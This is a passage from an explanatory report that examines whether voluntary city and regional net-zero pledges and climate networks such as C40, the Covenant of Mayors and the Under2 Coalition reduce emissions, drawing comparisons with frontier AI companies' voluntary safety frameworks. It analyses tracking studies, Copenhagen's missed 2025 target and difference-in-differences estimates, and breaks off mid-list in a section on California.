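# Do voluntary city and regional net-zero pledges cut emissions, and what does their record say about AI companies' safety commitments?

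## What cities, regions and AI companies have promised

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no outside body can enforce with a penalty. The alternative is a mandate, a legal duty with an authority that checks compliance and can impose a penalty. Cities, states and regions have been making voluntary pledges about greenhouse gases for about twenty years, mostly through climate networks, which are voluntary associations that set shared climate goals for their members. Many now promise net zero, meaning that removals of greenhouse gases (by growing forests, for example) balance any remaining emissions. According to UNFCCC (2024), the United Nations climate secretariat, 38% of cities with at least 500,000 people claim a net-zero commitment, as do 13% of the regions in the 25 countries that emit most. Since 2023, frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models,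 have made safety promises in much the same form.

### What a net-zero pledge covers

A net-zero pledge can require a government to cut most of its own emissions, or it can let the government rely heavily on cuts made elsewhere. Under the definition in the EU Covenant of Mayors' *FAQs*, a city has to cut its own emissions by at least 80% and may balance only the remainder with removals or equivalent measures. The Under2 Coalition, a network of states and regions, advises members against planning to use offsets, which are cuts or removals paid for outside their own territory. But in a filing with the UN, the Under2 Coalition (2026) confirmed that it neither requires nor restricts the use of carbon markets.

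An emissions inventory is a city's or region's own account of its emissions, by source and year. It usually covers emissions produced inside the border, such as those from fuel burned in cars and boilers, and emissions from generating the electricity that people there use. It usually omits emissions from making the steel, food and clothing that residents buy from elsewhere. If a city closes its cement works and buys the same cement from the next county, its inventory shows a cut even though total emissions haven't fallen. Under its current membership standards, C40, a network of large cities, expects members to deliver their city-wide emissions targets by 2030 at the latest, but only to "address" emissions from urban consumption.

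A mayor controls only part of either total. A city government runs its own buildings and often the buses, and it may have a say over planning, parking and building rules. It rarely decides how clean the national grid is or how efficient new cars must be, and it has even less control over a factory abroad. The Covenant of Mayors, a European network, therefore narrows the inventory to sectors under the local authority's direct influence. Signatories report at least three of four: municipal buildings, other non-residential buildings, homes and transport. A council owns only the first of these outright, so "direct influence" is a generous description. A city's inventory can therefore fall because a national government closed coal plants, or rise despite the mayor's efforts. States and regions tend to control more of the relevant policy. The NSW Government (2022), which runs the Australian state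 of New South Wales, lists energy, transport, agriculture, buildings and industry among the sectors where such governments can make policy.

### Three climate networks

C40 began on 4 October 2005, when Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, brought together representatives of 18 large cities at City Hall. The group was first called C20 and grew into C40 the following year through a partnership with Bill Clinton's climate initiative. According to C40's twentieth-anniversary handbook, cities pay no membership fee but must earn their place by meeting its Leadership Standards.

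Some of what C40 has asked of its members is easy to provide. Under the participation rules of C40 (2019), a city could earn ten points for its mayor's attendance and up to fifteen for posting case studies on the network's website. The standards for 2025 to 2030 are more demanding. Cities must be carrying out actions to deliver their 2030 targets, though the wording does not require them to hit those targets. By 2030 they must also have built climate goals into decisions across city government, including the budget. Members also need a climate plan, and the first criterion for one in C40's *Cities Climate Transition Framework* (2025) is that the current mayor or city leadership has publicly committed to net zero. C40 (2025) counted 92 of its 97 members as having a plan in line with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which nations aim to hold warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C.

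C40 reviews every member each year. A city that falls short of the standards for twelve consecutive months becomes "Inactive", and if it keeps failing, C40 can revoke its membership. In May 2026, C40 (2026) listed Dar es Salaam, Delhi, Durban and Vancouver as inactive. In November 2023, C40 (2023) had listed Abidjan, Amsterdam, Houston and Santiago. Abidjan, Amsterdam and Santiago are now back in full standing, and Houston is no longer listed as a member. Karachi lost its status for about three years. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that C40 restored it while the city's climate plan was still unfinished, expecting Karachi to complete the plan.

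The Covenant of Mayors is older than most net-zero pledges and far larger than C40. The European Commission launched it in 2008, and in 2017 it merged with a second initiative to form a worldwide body. The Global Covenant of Mayors (2025) counts 13,830 cities and local governments in 148 countries. Joining the European branch is free and requires a council vote and an online registration. The duties after that are mostly paperwork, though it is useful. Within two years, a signatory must submit targets, a plan and a baseline inventory of emissions in the year against which it will measure its cuts. It then reports on its actions every two years and on its emissions at least every four. Signatories promise to reach climate neutrality, which here means net zero, by 2050.

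The sanctions also concern paperwork. Covenant of Mayors – Europe (2021) told members that if they submitted no plan, it would grey out their online profile and suspend them until they did. In Armenia, 16 of the 28 communities that had joined were suspended, according to EcoLur's *Out of 28 Communities Having Joined "Covenant of Mayors"*. Any of them could return by submitting a plan. The European office will also remove signatories that never replaced their 2020 targets, but not until June 2027, more than six years after those targets expired, and they can rejoin by registering again. Its published rules mention no suspension for a city that files every report on time but misses its emissions target.

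The Under2 Coalition plays the same role for states and regions, with even less formal structure. It grew out of a 2014 meeting in San Francisco between Jerry Brown, then governor of California, and Franz Untersteller, then environment minister of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Twelve governments signed its founding memorandum in May 2015 (Climate Group, *Under2 Coalition*, 2024). The name referred both to 2°C of warming and to a goal of less than two tonnes of emissions per person per year by 2050. In 2021 the coalition adopted net zero instead, and Climate Group, the non-profit that serves as its secretariat, announced that net-zero targets would become "a baseline for membership". The secretariat now counts 183 member governments in 36 countries. It counted more than 220 in 2020, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of member.

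The updated text is looser than the announcement. In the Under2 Coalition's *Under2 Memorandum of Understanding* (2022), the parties agree to pursue a path consistent with net zero by 2050 "as a Coalition", and individually "as soon as possible". Read literally, this gives no single state a deadline. Each chooses its own route to 2030, and the document ends by stating that it is "neither a contract nor a treaty". According to the coalition's 2026 filing, the coalition has no mechanism for removing a member that does not comply. It encourages annual reporting but does not require it, prescribes no accounting standard for inventories, and lists "reporting fatigue" among its difficulties.

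None of the three can do more to a member than withdraw its badge, and the Under2 Coalition has no procedure for doing even that.

### What AI companies have promised

The most detailed promises are the ones that companies write for themselves. A safety framework is a frontier AI company's published policy on testing for severe risks and on what it will do if it finds them. Most are built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon. If testing shows that a model crosses it, the company tightens its protections against theft and misuse. Many frameworks add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not in place. In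 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. Nine contain conditions for halting a release and eight contain conditions for halting development. Companies can also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

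In July 2023 the White House obtained the same eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, to protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor these promises or a penalty for breaking them. The Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement, in a story carried by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that some commitments called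 for outside oversight but did not name an auditor. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the administration announced at the same time that it would pursue legislation. This created a regulatory threat, the prospect that a legislature will impose binding rules if voluntary action falls short, which can give a company a reason to keep a promise even when there is no penalty for breaking it.

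The third set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments secured from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more have joined since. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, but several had not done so by December 2025. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than the White House commitments in one respect. Companies must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", must not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

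### Three questions about a pledge

People who ask whether pledges predict cuts usually want to know whether signers meet their targets, whether signers cut more than non-signers, or whether signing caused the difference. The answers can differ, as an invented example shows. Ten cities sign a pledge in 2015 to cut emissions by 40% within ten years, and ten others do not. The figures are averages per city, in arbitrary units.

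| | Cities that signed | Cities that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2005 | 128 | 120 |
| Emissions in 2015, the year of signing | 100 | 100 |
| Target for 2025 | 60 | none |
| Emissions in 2025 | 70 | 80 |

The signers cut emissions by 30 units, short of the 40 they had promised but 10 more than their neighbours cut. In the decade before anyone signed, the future signers had already cut 28 units and their neighbours 20. If the signers had continued at that pace, their emissions would have fallen to 72 units. They fell to 70, so signing accounts for about 2 of the 30 units, and only if nothing else changed for those cities in 2015.

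The other 8 units of the gap are a selection effect, a difference between signers and non-signers that existed before signing, because greener cities join green networks. The usual way to deal with this is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that joined something with the change over the same period in a group that did not. Applied to the years 2015 to 2025 alone, however, this method would credit the pledge with all 10 units, because it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, and the 2005 figures show that they were not doing so before.

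The answer to the first question also depends on how hard the target was. If the same ten cities had promised a 25% cut, they would have beaten their target on average with the same emissions.

Networks' own figures tend to mix up the three questions. C40's handbook reports that 73% of the member cities with data have passed their peak emissions, but a city can be past its peak and well behind its target. Three in four are cutting emissions faster than their national governments, but this compares them with whole countries, including farms and heavy industry, rather than with similar cities outside the network. And 75% of members report that belonging to C40 made them act faster, which is evidence about cause but relies on the members' own word. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, examined only the first question when it studied more than 2,300 Covenant municipalities.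 Their energy use had fallen by 6% between their baseline and their latest inventories, and the centre expected them to fall short of their own estimates for 2030.

The same confusion is possible with AI companies. Anthropic promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and it has kept that promise. But it had published the first version eight months before the summit, so it is hard to credit the promise with the framework's existence. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

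## Checking a city against its own target

Many cities make promises too vague to break, and cities usually measure their own emissions. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a city met its target, even though this looks like the easiest of the three questions because it requires only the promise and two emissions inventories. Before looking at any results, it helps to write down the baseline year, which emissions the target covers, any interim target, the rules on offsets and the dates on which the city must report. The next, harder step is to find emissions data that the city did not produce.

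### Pinning down the promise

The baseline year determines how much of its past emissions cuts a city can count toward its target. The invented signers in the earlier table can report a cut of 30% against 2015 or 45% against 2005. In its first phase, which ran until 2020, the Covenant of Mayors told members to use 1990 or the first later year with good data, but no later than 2005. But 55% of the accepted plans started from 2005, 2006 or 2007, and a few from as late as 2015. European emissions have been falling since 1990, so two towns with the same 20% target but different baseline years could have very different amounts left to cut.

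Which emissions a target covers can matter even more. The City of Copenhagen's *CPH Climate Strategy 2035* (2026) puts emissions inside the city boundary at 1.2 tonnes per resident a year, and emissions from everything residents consume at about 10 tonnes. A city could eliminate the emissions inside its boundary without reducing most of those from its residents' consumption.

A 2050 pledge with no interim target cannot be missed until 2050, when a later mayor may have to answer for it. Offsets and removals also need checking, because a city that plans to rely on them has promised a smaller cut than its headline target suggests. In *European cities plan to offset a fifth of emissions through carbon removal*, Puja Das (2026), a journalist at the Indian magazine Down To Earth, describes research on 103 European cities that plan to be climate neutral by 2030. Das reports that these cities rely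 heavily on land-based removals, such as tree planting, and that few have a clear strategy for obtaining them.

Members of the Covenant's first phase promised to cut emissions by at least 20% by 2020, but the Covenant never asked them for an inventory for that year. As a result, nobody can say how many of them met the target on time.

The Net Zero Tracker, a database run by four research groups, applies a similar checklist to the net-zero targets of large cities and of regions in the biggest emitting countries. For cities and regions, Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, used seven criteria:

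- The government has formally adopted the target and not merely proposed it.
- The target year is 2050 or earlier (they waived this outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries).
- There is an interim target.
- A published plan explains how the government will meet both targets.
- The government reports on its progress every year.
- It has stated whether, and on what conditions, it will use carbon credits.
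- The target covers all greenhouse gases and not only carbon dioxide.

Only 13 of 337 cities (4%) and 14 of 216 regions (6.5%) met all seven criteria. The share of cities had not changed since 2024, while the share of regions had risen from 3.5%. Most governments do reasonably well on the formalities, and more than 70% of city targets come with a plan. They do worse on the items that would let outsiders detect failures. Nearly 60% of regional targets have no annual progress reports, nearly a third cover only carbon dioxide, and few regions explain clearly how they will use credits. Cities do slightly worse on most criteria.

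An all-or-nothing score is harsh, since a city that reports every two years fails along with one that never reports. The score also covers only the promise. Straub and colleagues did not assess whether anyone was carrying out the plans or cutting emissions, so a pass means only that a target can be checked. They also found that four Brazilian states (Acre, Amapá, Rondônia and Tocantins) had signed the Under2 memorandum but showed no sign of intending to adopt a net-zero target, which leaves only their signatures to check.

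### How a home-made inventory goes wrong

To compile an emissions inventory, officials estimate how much of each fuel the city used and multiply that by an emission factor, the tonnes of carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. They do the same for electricity and add estimates for sources such as waste. Errors can enter at any step, and there were many in the Covenant's first phase.

Some of the errors were clerical. Officials sometimes entered the amount of a fuel but forgot the emission factor, and the Covenant's reporting platform treated the missing factor as zero, so a town's heating oil, for example, would have appeared to produce no emissions. Other errors made emissions appear to rise. Several small towns probably left a sector out of their baseline because they had no data for it, then included it once the data arrived.

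Changes of method can distort the comparison more. The Covenant let members use standard factors, which count emissions where people burn the fuel, or life-cycle factors, which add the emissions from producing and transporting it. Standard factors give a total 11.5% lower on average. Members could also report either carbon dioxide alone or all greenhouse gases, and carbon dioxide accounts for about 85% of the warming effect of Europe's emissions. If a city used life-cycle factors and all greenhouse gases for its baseline, then standard factors and carbon dioxide alone for its next inventory, its total would fall to 0.885 × 0.85, or about 75% of the original. It would beat the 20% target without cutting any emissions. This is close to a worst case, because the 85% average includes farming and the effect would be smaller in a city inventory made up mainly of fuel and electricity. Analysts can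 also correct for the switch if they notice it.

Like the national grid, the weather affects a city's totals, because a mild winter reduces heating. Copenhagen's city government told councillors in a September 2025 memo (Københavns Kommune, *Orientering om status for KBH 2025 Klimaplanen*, 2025) that if 2025 emissions came in above the forecast, this would be due more to emission factors and the weather than to unfinished projects. The same reasoning must apply if emissions come in below the forecast.

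Errors like these would largely cancel out across many cities if they were random, but Kevin Gurney and colleagues reported in 2021 that US cities tend to under-report their emissions. This matters a lot for estimating a city's total emissions, but less for checking a percentage target. A city that emits 100 units and reports 80, then emits 75 and reports 60, has correctly reported a cut of 25%. The percentage is wrong when the unreported emissions change at a different rate from the reported ones, for instance if a city counts its shrinking coal use and leaves out its growing road traffic.

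The remedy is to use data that the city did not compile. Congedo, Colazzo and colleagues (2025) did this for Apulia and Sicily in *CO2 emission changes in two Italian regions*. Instead of using the inventories of the Covenant's members, they took each province's energy use from the Italian environment ministry and the national grid operator, converted it to carbon dioxide with one set of factors, and compared the years before and after most of the province's local plans were approved. Emissions fell by 12.1% in Apulia, where 45.5% of municipalities had approved plans, and by 21.2% in Sicily, where 87.7% did. So at least some of the reductions that towns in these two regions reported were real. But each province contains both towns that signed and towns that did not, so this method cannot establish whether a particular town met its target or whether its plan was the reason. For a single city,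 national energy statistics are better as a check on the inventory than as a replacement for it. A reported 40% cut, for example, needs explaining if energy use in the province has barely changed.

### What the tracking studies found

Markolf, Azevedo and colleagues (2020) examined the 100 largest US cities in *Pledges and Progress*, a report for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Only 45 had both a target for cutting emissions and a baseline inventory. Another 22 had promised cuts but lacked a target or a baseline, so nobody could check their progress. Thirty-two of the 45 had published at least one inventory since 2010 to compare with the baseline. Emissions had fallen in 26 of these cities and risen in six, with changes ranging from a 47% fall in Los Angeles to a 39% rise in Tucson, which had sprawled.

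Emissions often fell by less than the targets required. About two-thirds of the cities were behind their targeted levels. Chicago's emissions were 50% above its targeted level, while those of Greensboro, North Carolina, were 20% below. The data were also old. None of the 45 cities had an inventory for 2018 or 2019, and the Los Angeles figure dated from 2013. A mayor elected on a climate promise could have served a full term before the public could see what had happened to emissions.

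European results look better. Angel Hsu and colleagues found in 2020 that about 60% of the Covenant cities they studied were on track. For each of the 1,066 municipalities with a later emissions inventory, they drew a straight line from the baseline to the target and checked whether the latest inventory was above or below it. This method suits places where emissions fall steadily, but in many towns they don't. Also, only 40% of the Covenant's plans began in their baseline year, so for the others the line covers years when the town had no plan.

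A simpler test is whether a city has reached its target. By the end of 2020, 1,643 local authorities in the European Union had an approved plan and a usable later emissions inventory. That inventory typically covered 2014, six years before the deadline. By then, 39.9% had already met their targets, while 13% were emitting more than in their baseline year. The average cut was 19.6%, just short of the minimum they had promised.

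That was a success in terms of emissions, but it is weaker evidence that towns keep their promises, for two reasons. First, the targets were modest. About 80% of authorities promised a cut of less than 25%, at a time when European emissions were falling anyway. Second, in towns of under 50,000 people, the size of the target had no relation to the size of the cut. The correlation was −0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In larger places it was 0.20, which is still weak.

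The largest reported cuts are the hardest to attribute to local government. Kalamaria, in Greece, reported a cut of 83%, about three and a half times its target. Among small authorities that reported cuts of 60 to 80%, transport accounted for two-thirds of the reduction. Yet towns of that size usually have no public transport network, and municipal vehicles make up a small share of local traffic. National policy, better technology or a change in how emissions were counted could each produce such a result.

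The Joint Research Centre's forecast for 2030, mentioned earlier, is less cheerful, and the targets for that year are also much higher.

### The cities that never reported

All these rates cover only cities that reported. In *European Cities Leading The Fight Against Climate Change*, Kona, Bertoldi and colleagues found that by September 2015, 4,542 authorities had submitted plans and 122 of them (3%) had filed a full monitoring report. Those 122 had together cut emissions by 23%, already more than the 20% they had promised for 2020.

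Many of the other 4,420 did not yet owe a full report, which is due four years after the plan. But all those plans had passed the four-year mark by September 2019, and at the end of 2020 only about 1,700 authorities in the European Union had filed a later inventory. That count leaves out members outside the European Union, but they were too few to explain the gap.

How much this matters depends on what one assumes about the authorities without usable reports. In the European Union, 5,636 authorities had approved plans in the first phase. Of these, 1,643 had usable reports, and about 656 of those had met their targets. Whether the 3,993 without usable reports met theirs is unknown.

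| Assumption about the 3,993 without usable reports | Authorities that had met their target | Share of all 5,636 |
|---|---|---|
| None had met it | 656 | 12% |
| They were half as likely to have met it as those that reported | 1,453 | 26% |
| They were equally likely | 2,249 | 40% |
| All had met it | 4,649 | 82% |

The usual headline figure of 40%, in the third row, holds only if a city's failure to report is unrelated to how much it cut. There is some reason to doubt that. Small authorities cut more when their own staff had worked on the plan, and less when they had hired consultants. Consultants' contracts often ended once the plan was written, so nobody had the job of carrying it out or measuring the result. This would lead to both small cuts and missing reports. Congedo and colleagues also cite interviews showing that some municipalities had joined for political visibility and saw monitoring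 as a bureaucratic burden.

Size is weak evidence for the opposite, because large authorities were more likely to report but small ones were a little more likely to have met their targets (41% against 36%). On balance, the true figure for that date was probably between those in the second and third rows. It may well have been higher by 2020, since the towns had six more years, but without a final inventory that is a guess.

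The American figures are just as sensitive to how cities without a later inventory are counted. If a third of the 32 measured cities were on track, that is about 11 cities. Another 13 cities had a target but no later inventory. Counting them all as failures puts 24% of the 45 cities on track, and counting them all as successes puts 53% on track. A missing inventory is weaker evidence of failure here, because six of the 13 had a baseline of 2014 or later and were hardly due for a second inventory.

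C40's figure of 73% of cities past their peak has the same gap, since it covers only members "for which we have data". In October 2026 the mayors of London and Freetown, who chair the network, repeated the figure in the foreword to C40's annual report and credited it to almost 1,600 policies that city leaders had introduced over the past decade. That is about a third more than the count in C40's earlier anniversary handbook, which was just over 1,200, but the percentage is the same. Neither document gives the number of cities with data. If there were 70, for example, 73% would be 51 cities, or just over half of the network's 97 members. To use the figure, a reader would need that number, the year of each inventory and who compiled it.

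### Copenhagen's 2025 target

Copenhagen is a good test because its promise was unusually easy to check. On 23 August 2012 the city council adopted a plan to make the city carbon neutral by 2025, which no other capital had promised. The plan used 2010 as its baseline, and the city published accounts every year. C40 certified the plan as compatible with the Paris Agreement, according to Københavns Kommune (2025). The deadline was also close enough that some of the politicians who set it could expect to see the result.

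Most of the promised cut happened. Emissions in 2024 were 78.6% below the 2010 level, according to Københavns Kommune's *Orientering om CO2-regnskab 2024* (2025). They had been falling steadily since 2005, seven years before the council adopted the plan, so the plan cannot have caused the whole decline. The main change was in energy, where the city and its utilities almost stopped using fossil fuels.

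The last fifth depended on a single carbon capture plant, so anyone reading the plan could have asked what would happen if it wasn't built. ARC, a waste company that the city part-owns, was to use the plant to capture carbon dioxide from the chimney of its incinerator at Amager Bakke. In the list of measures that Københavns Kommune published in 2025, the plant accounted for 391,000 tonnes a year. The next largest measure, a switch to zero-emission buses, accounted for 15,900.

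In August 2022, The Copenhagen Post's *Copenhagen abandons 2025 CO2-neutrality goal* (2022) reported that ARC could not meet the conditions for state money to develop carbon capture. Line Barfod, the mayor for technical and environmental affairs, accused the state of setting criteria that it knew the plant would fail. The government replied that other municipal plants had qualified. Whoever was right, the city had promised a result that it could not deliver without state money.

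The project later revived but stalled again in August 2025, when the energy company E.ON, which had planned to build the plant with ARC, decided not to submit a preliminary bid for a new state fund of 28 billion kroner. The city now expects no carbon capture there before 2030.

Copenhagen missed its neutrality target. The city's forecast for 2025 was a cut of about 80%, with just under 450,000 tonnes of emissions remaining and nothing to balance them. The City of Copenhagen describes the target as "not met in its entirety", which understates the shortfall. The official 2025 accounts and the final report on the plan were due in autumn 2026. They may change the percentage slightly, but the gap is far too large for a revision to close.

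This verdict is based on the city's own figures. Its technical and environmental department compiles the accounts, using a method that the city has refined and that is based on the UN climate panel's rules, according to Københavns Kommune (2026). Self-reported figures normally call for caution, especially the 80% here. The missed target is more credible because the city has little reason to invent its own failure.

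Copenhagen's pledge was wrong as a forecast but fairly good as a description of where emissions were heading. C40's certificate gave no protection against a miss, because C40 had certified a plan and could not certify the money for a carbon capture plant. The city also got much of its reward in advance, during the ten years before it had to admit that it would miss the target. Christiansen and Hougaard (2022), who wrote about the episode at the time, note that Copenhagen had enjoyed international recognition and a "significant branding boost" since launching the plan.

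Copenhagen has since pledged to be climate neutral by 2030, under a contract with the European Union, and by 2035 to remove more greenhouse gas than it emits. Checking these pledges will mean starting again with the definitions, because the city has changed what it counts. The old accounts split the emissions from burning waste with other municipalities on the same heating network. The new ones include all energy production inside the boundary, whoever uses the energy. As a result, the city expects to start the new strategy in 2026 with just over 750,000 tonnes, although it expected to end the old plan with 450,000. The City of Copenhagen warns readers not to compare the two figures, and it deserves credit for choosing the wider boundary. It expects emissions to fall to about 500,000 tonnes by 2035 without new measures, mainly because drivers will switch to electric cars. Getting from there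 to below zero will again require large-scale carbon capture.

In August 2026, the council of Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, moved its carbon neutrality target from 2030 to 2035, according to B.T.'s *Aarhus udskyder klimaneutralitet i 2030 med fem år* (2026). In 2031, a database that records only current targets will show Aarhus with four years left, so anyone checking a pledge should keep a copy of the original.

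## Whether joining a climate network lowers a city's emissions

Copenhagen belongs to C40 and has cut its emissions by more than three-quarters since 2010, but emissions were already falling when it adopted its climate plan. Measuring what membership contributed requires knowing what the city would have emitted outside the network. Nobody can observe that, so researchers compare member cities with cities that did not join. In the better studies of this kind, the estimated reduction from joining ranges from zero to a few percent of a city's emissions.

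### How the comparison works

For the invented cities in the first section, difference-in-differences subtracts the non-signers' change between 2015 and 2025 from the signers' change:

(70 − 100) − (80 − 100) = −10

Measuring each group against its own starting point removes whatever stays fixed about a city, such as a cold climate or a large port. Subtracting the non-members' change removes whatever affects all the cities at once, such as a recession or cheaper solar panels. The remaining 10 units are the effect of joining only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody joined, which is called the parallel-trends assumption.

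Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because it concerns something that did not happen. They usually check it by repeating the calculation for the years before anyone joined, when the result should be zero. The invented cities fail this check because their result is (100 − 128) − (100 − 120) = −8.

Comparisons between members and non-members can also mislead because the cities differ in size. In the largest study of C40, the average member emits 32.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the average non-member 3.8 million. If emissions fell by 10% everywhere for reasons unrelated to the network, the average member would cut 3.3 million tonnes and the average non-member 0.4 million. Anyone comparing tonnes would wrongly attribute the difference of 2.9 million tonnes to C40. Comparing percentage changes avoids this. Choosing non-members of similar size, or allowing each city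 its own trend, also helps.

A further problem arises when cities join in different years. The standard regression adjusts for each city's average emissions and for yearly changes common to all cities, then estimates how much emissions differ once a city has joined. It uses early joiners as part of the comparison group for later ones. Suppose membership lowers emissions by one unit in the first year, two in the second and so on, and that one city joins in 2006 and another in 2010. Between 2009 and 2010, the network lowers both cities' emissions by one unit, so comparing them makes it look as if joining in 2010 had no effect. If the early joiner's cuts were speeding up, joining would even appear to raise emissions.

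Statisticians have developed two main ways around this. Callaway and Sant'Anna separately compare each year's group of joiners with only those cities that have not joined yet, then average the results. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess use only data from years when a city was not a member to predict what each member would have emitted outside the network, then subtract that prediction from the city's actual emissions.

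### What C40 membership changed

Lot, Goyal and Hoppe (2025), in *Do Transnational Municipal Networks Accelerate the Net-Zero Transition?*, used all three methods on 795 cities in OECD countries between 2002 and 2018. Of these, 43 were C40 members, and 40 had joined during the period. They took fossil-fuel emissions from ODIAC, a global emissions map, rather than from the cities' own inventories. They allowed for differences in population, density, economic output, weather, the quality of national government and the powers of regional governments.

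The table gives their estimates in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A negative number means that membership lowered emissions. The 95% interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The last column is the lower end of each interval divided by the average member's emissions of 32.7 million tonnes.

| Method | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Largest cut within the interval |
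|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression, with a separate trend for each city | 0.57 | −0.83 to 1.98 | 2.5% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 1.06 | −1.30 to 3.33 | 4.0% |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | −0.17 | −1.19 to 0.86 | 3.6% |

All three intervals include zero, so there is no sign that joining C40 lowered emissions. They also rule out a large effect, at least in these data: a 10% cut would be 3.3 million tonnes, far more than the largest cut in any of the intervals. If C40 members made large cuts in these years, they would apparently have made most of them without joining.

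The intervals do not rule out a useful effect. A 4% cut across all 43 members would be about 56 million tonnes a year, roughly what Finland emitted in 2017. That would be a very good result for a network that runs on advice and annual reviews, but it would be hard to detect because the sample has so few members and their emissions vary enormously. Tokyo alone emitted up to 195 million tonnes a year.

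Of the three estimates, the −0.17 is the most useful because it averages the first five years after joining and includes only groups of joiners with data for every year from three years before joining to five years after. Follow-up periods from two to eight years also produced no significant effect. The standard regression is less useful because it has the problem with joining dates described above, and its separate straight-line trend for each city can absorb part of an effect that builds up gradually. The 1.06 is the least informative because only the cities that joined in 2005 had enough later data for its method, and the study's chart of effects by year stops at the year of joining.

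Lot and colleagues also found no significant effect when they used emissions per person, allowed for a delay of one to three years, or paired each member with a non-member that had been similar in 2004. *Transnational Municipal Networks not a panacea* (Lot, 2021), an earlier version of the work, avoided the problem of size by using the percentage change in emissions. It covered 650 cities, 41 of them members, and again found no significant link with membership.

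The two versions disagree, however, about government effectiveness. In the thesis, cities in countries with more effective governments cut emissions faster, by 2.2% a year, but in the article, more effective government is associated with higher emissions. Unlike the C40 result, this one did not hold when the method changed, so it would be unwise to rely on the study for anything except its finding on membership.

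### What the C40 comparison could miss

The emissions map is the most serious weakness. ODIAC starts from national totals of fuel use, assigns large power plants' emissions to their locations, and spreads most of the rest according to how brightly each area shines at night. If a city insulates its homes and burns less gas, the national total falls slightly, but the map spreads the saving over every lit area in the country, so the city's own figure barely changes. The map can show the effect of closing a power plant, but it could miss much of what a city does to cut emissions from buildings and traffic.

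Lot and colleagues defend the map by pointing out that its figures correlate strongly with those that cities report. But Tokyo emits more than Rolleston, a small town in New Zealand, in any dataset, so a strong correlation across cities of such different sizes doesn't show that the map tracks changes in one city from year to year.

The study also measured areas larger than those mayors govern. It used functional urban areas, which include a city and the surrounding places from which people commute. If a city government's territory accounts for half the area's emissions, a 4% cut across the area could be an 8% cut inside the city limits.

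Thousands of European towns outside C40 had signed the Covenant of Mayors, and others had set targets without joining any network. The study's comparison group therefore includes many cities that had made similar pledges. If every climate pledge lowered emissions by 5%, C40 membership would still show no effect relative to those cities. The result is much better evidence about what C40 adds to other efforts than about whether pledging works at all.

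The data end in 2018, before most cities had promised net zero and before C40's current standards. A city that joined in 2007 accepted much weaker obligations than members have now, but the study treats both kinds of membership as the same. The stricter rules may have lowered emissions since then, but there is no comparable evidence that they have.

Interviews about two member cities, Copenhagen and Bogotá, suggest why an effect might be small. Lot and colleagues spoke to at least two people about each city, among them C40 staff, city officials and researchers. C40 had helped both cities raise or maintain their ambitions, but it had little influence on whether they carried out their plans. Copenhagen had money, expertise and departments that worked together before it joined. Bogotá had less of all this and got more from C40, including staff and some of its funding. But it had not implemented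 any of its plans, half of which were still at the scoping stage, and its emissions had risen. The main obstacles in the two cities were national policy, money, changes of political leadership, and getting businesses and residents involved, which C40 can advise on but can't remove.

### The fall in emissions before joining

With the Callaway and Sant'Anna method, members' emissions fell significantly in the year before they joined, when the network should have had no effect. They fell by 2.15 million tonnes (interval 0.78 to 3.25 million), or 6.6% of the average member's emissions. A formal test rejected the parallel-trends assumption, because a departure this large would be very unlikely if the assumption held (p = 0.003).

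Cities that were already cutting emissions may have been more likely to join (a selection effect), or cities may have cut emissions in order to qualify, in which case the network deserves some of the credit. Lot and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

The dates favour selection as the explanation. When the researchers repeated the analysis on matched cities, the fall in emissions persisted among those that joined in 2005. C40 first met in October of that year, so its founding members could hardly have cut emissions in 2004 to meet its entry requirements. Cities that joined later, when the requirements were stricter, might have cut emissions to qualify, but the study offers no separate evidence of this.

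The fall may also be due to chance. The Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess method showed no significant difference between members and non-members before the members joined (p = 0.57). It pools several years and groups of joiners, so an unusual year for one group would affect the result less.

If the fall was real, it also affects the later estimate, because the Callaway and Sant'Anna method measures every later change from the year before joining. If emissions were unusually low then, their return to normal would look like an increase caused by membership and could hide a small cut. This is another reason not to draw conclusions from the positive estimate of 1.06.

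### Greener residents in California

California provides a clearer example of selection. Millard-Ball (2012), in *Do City Climate Plans Reduce Emissions?*, studied 478 of the state's cities. Some had joined Cities for Climate Protection, a campaign whose members promise to compile an emissions inventory, set a target and write a plan. Few cities had repeated inventories, and those that did were already working on climate plans, so there were no emissions data for a fair comparison. Millard-Ball used eight measures of what cities and their residents were doing instead:

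- certified green building projects
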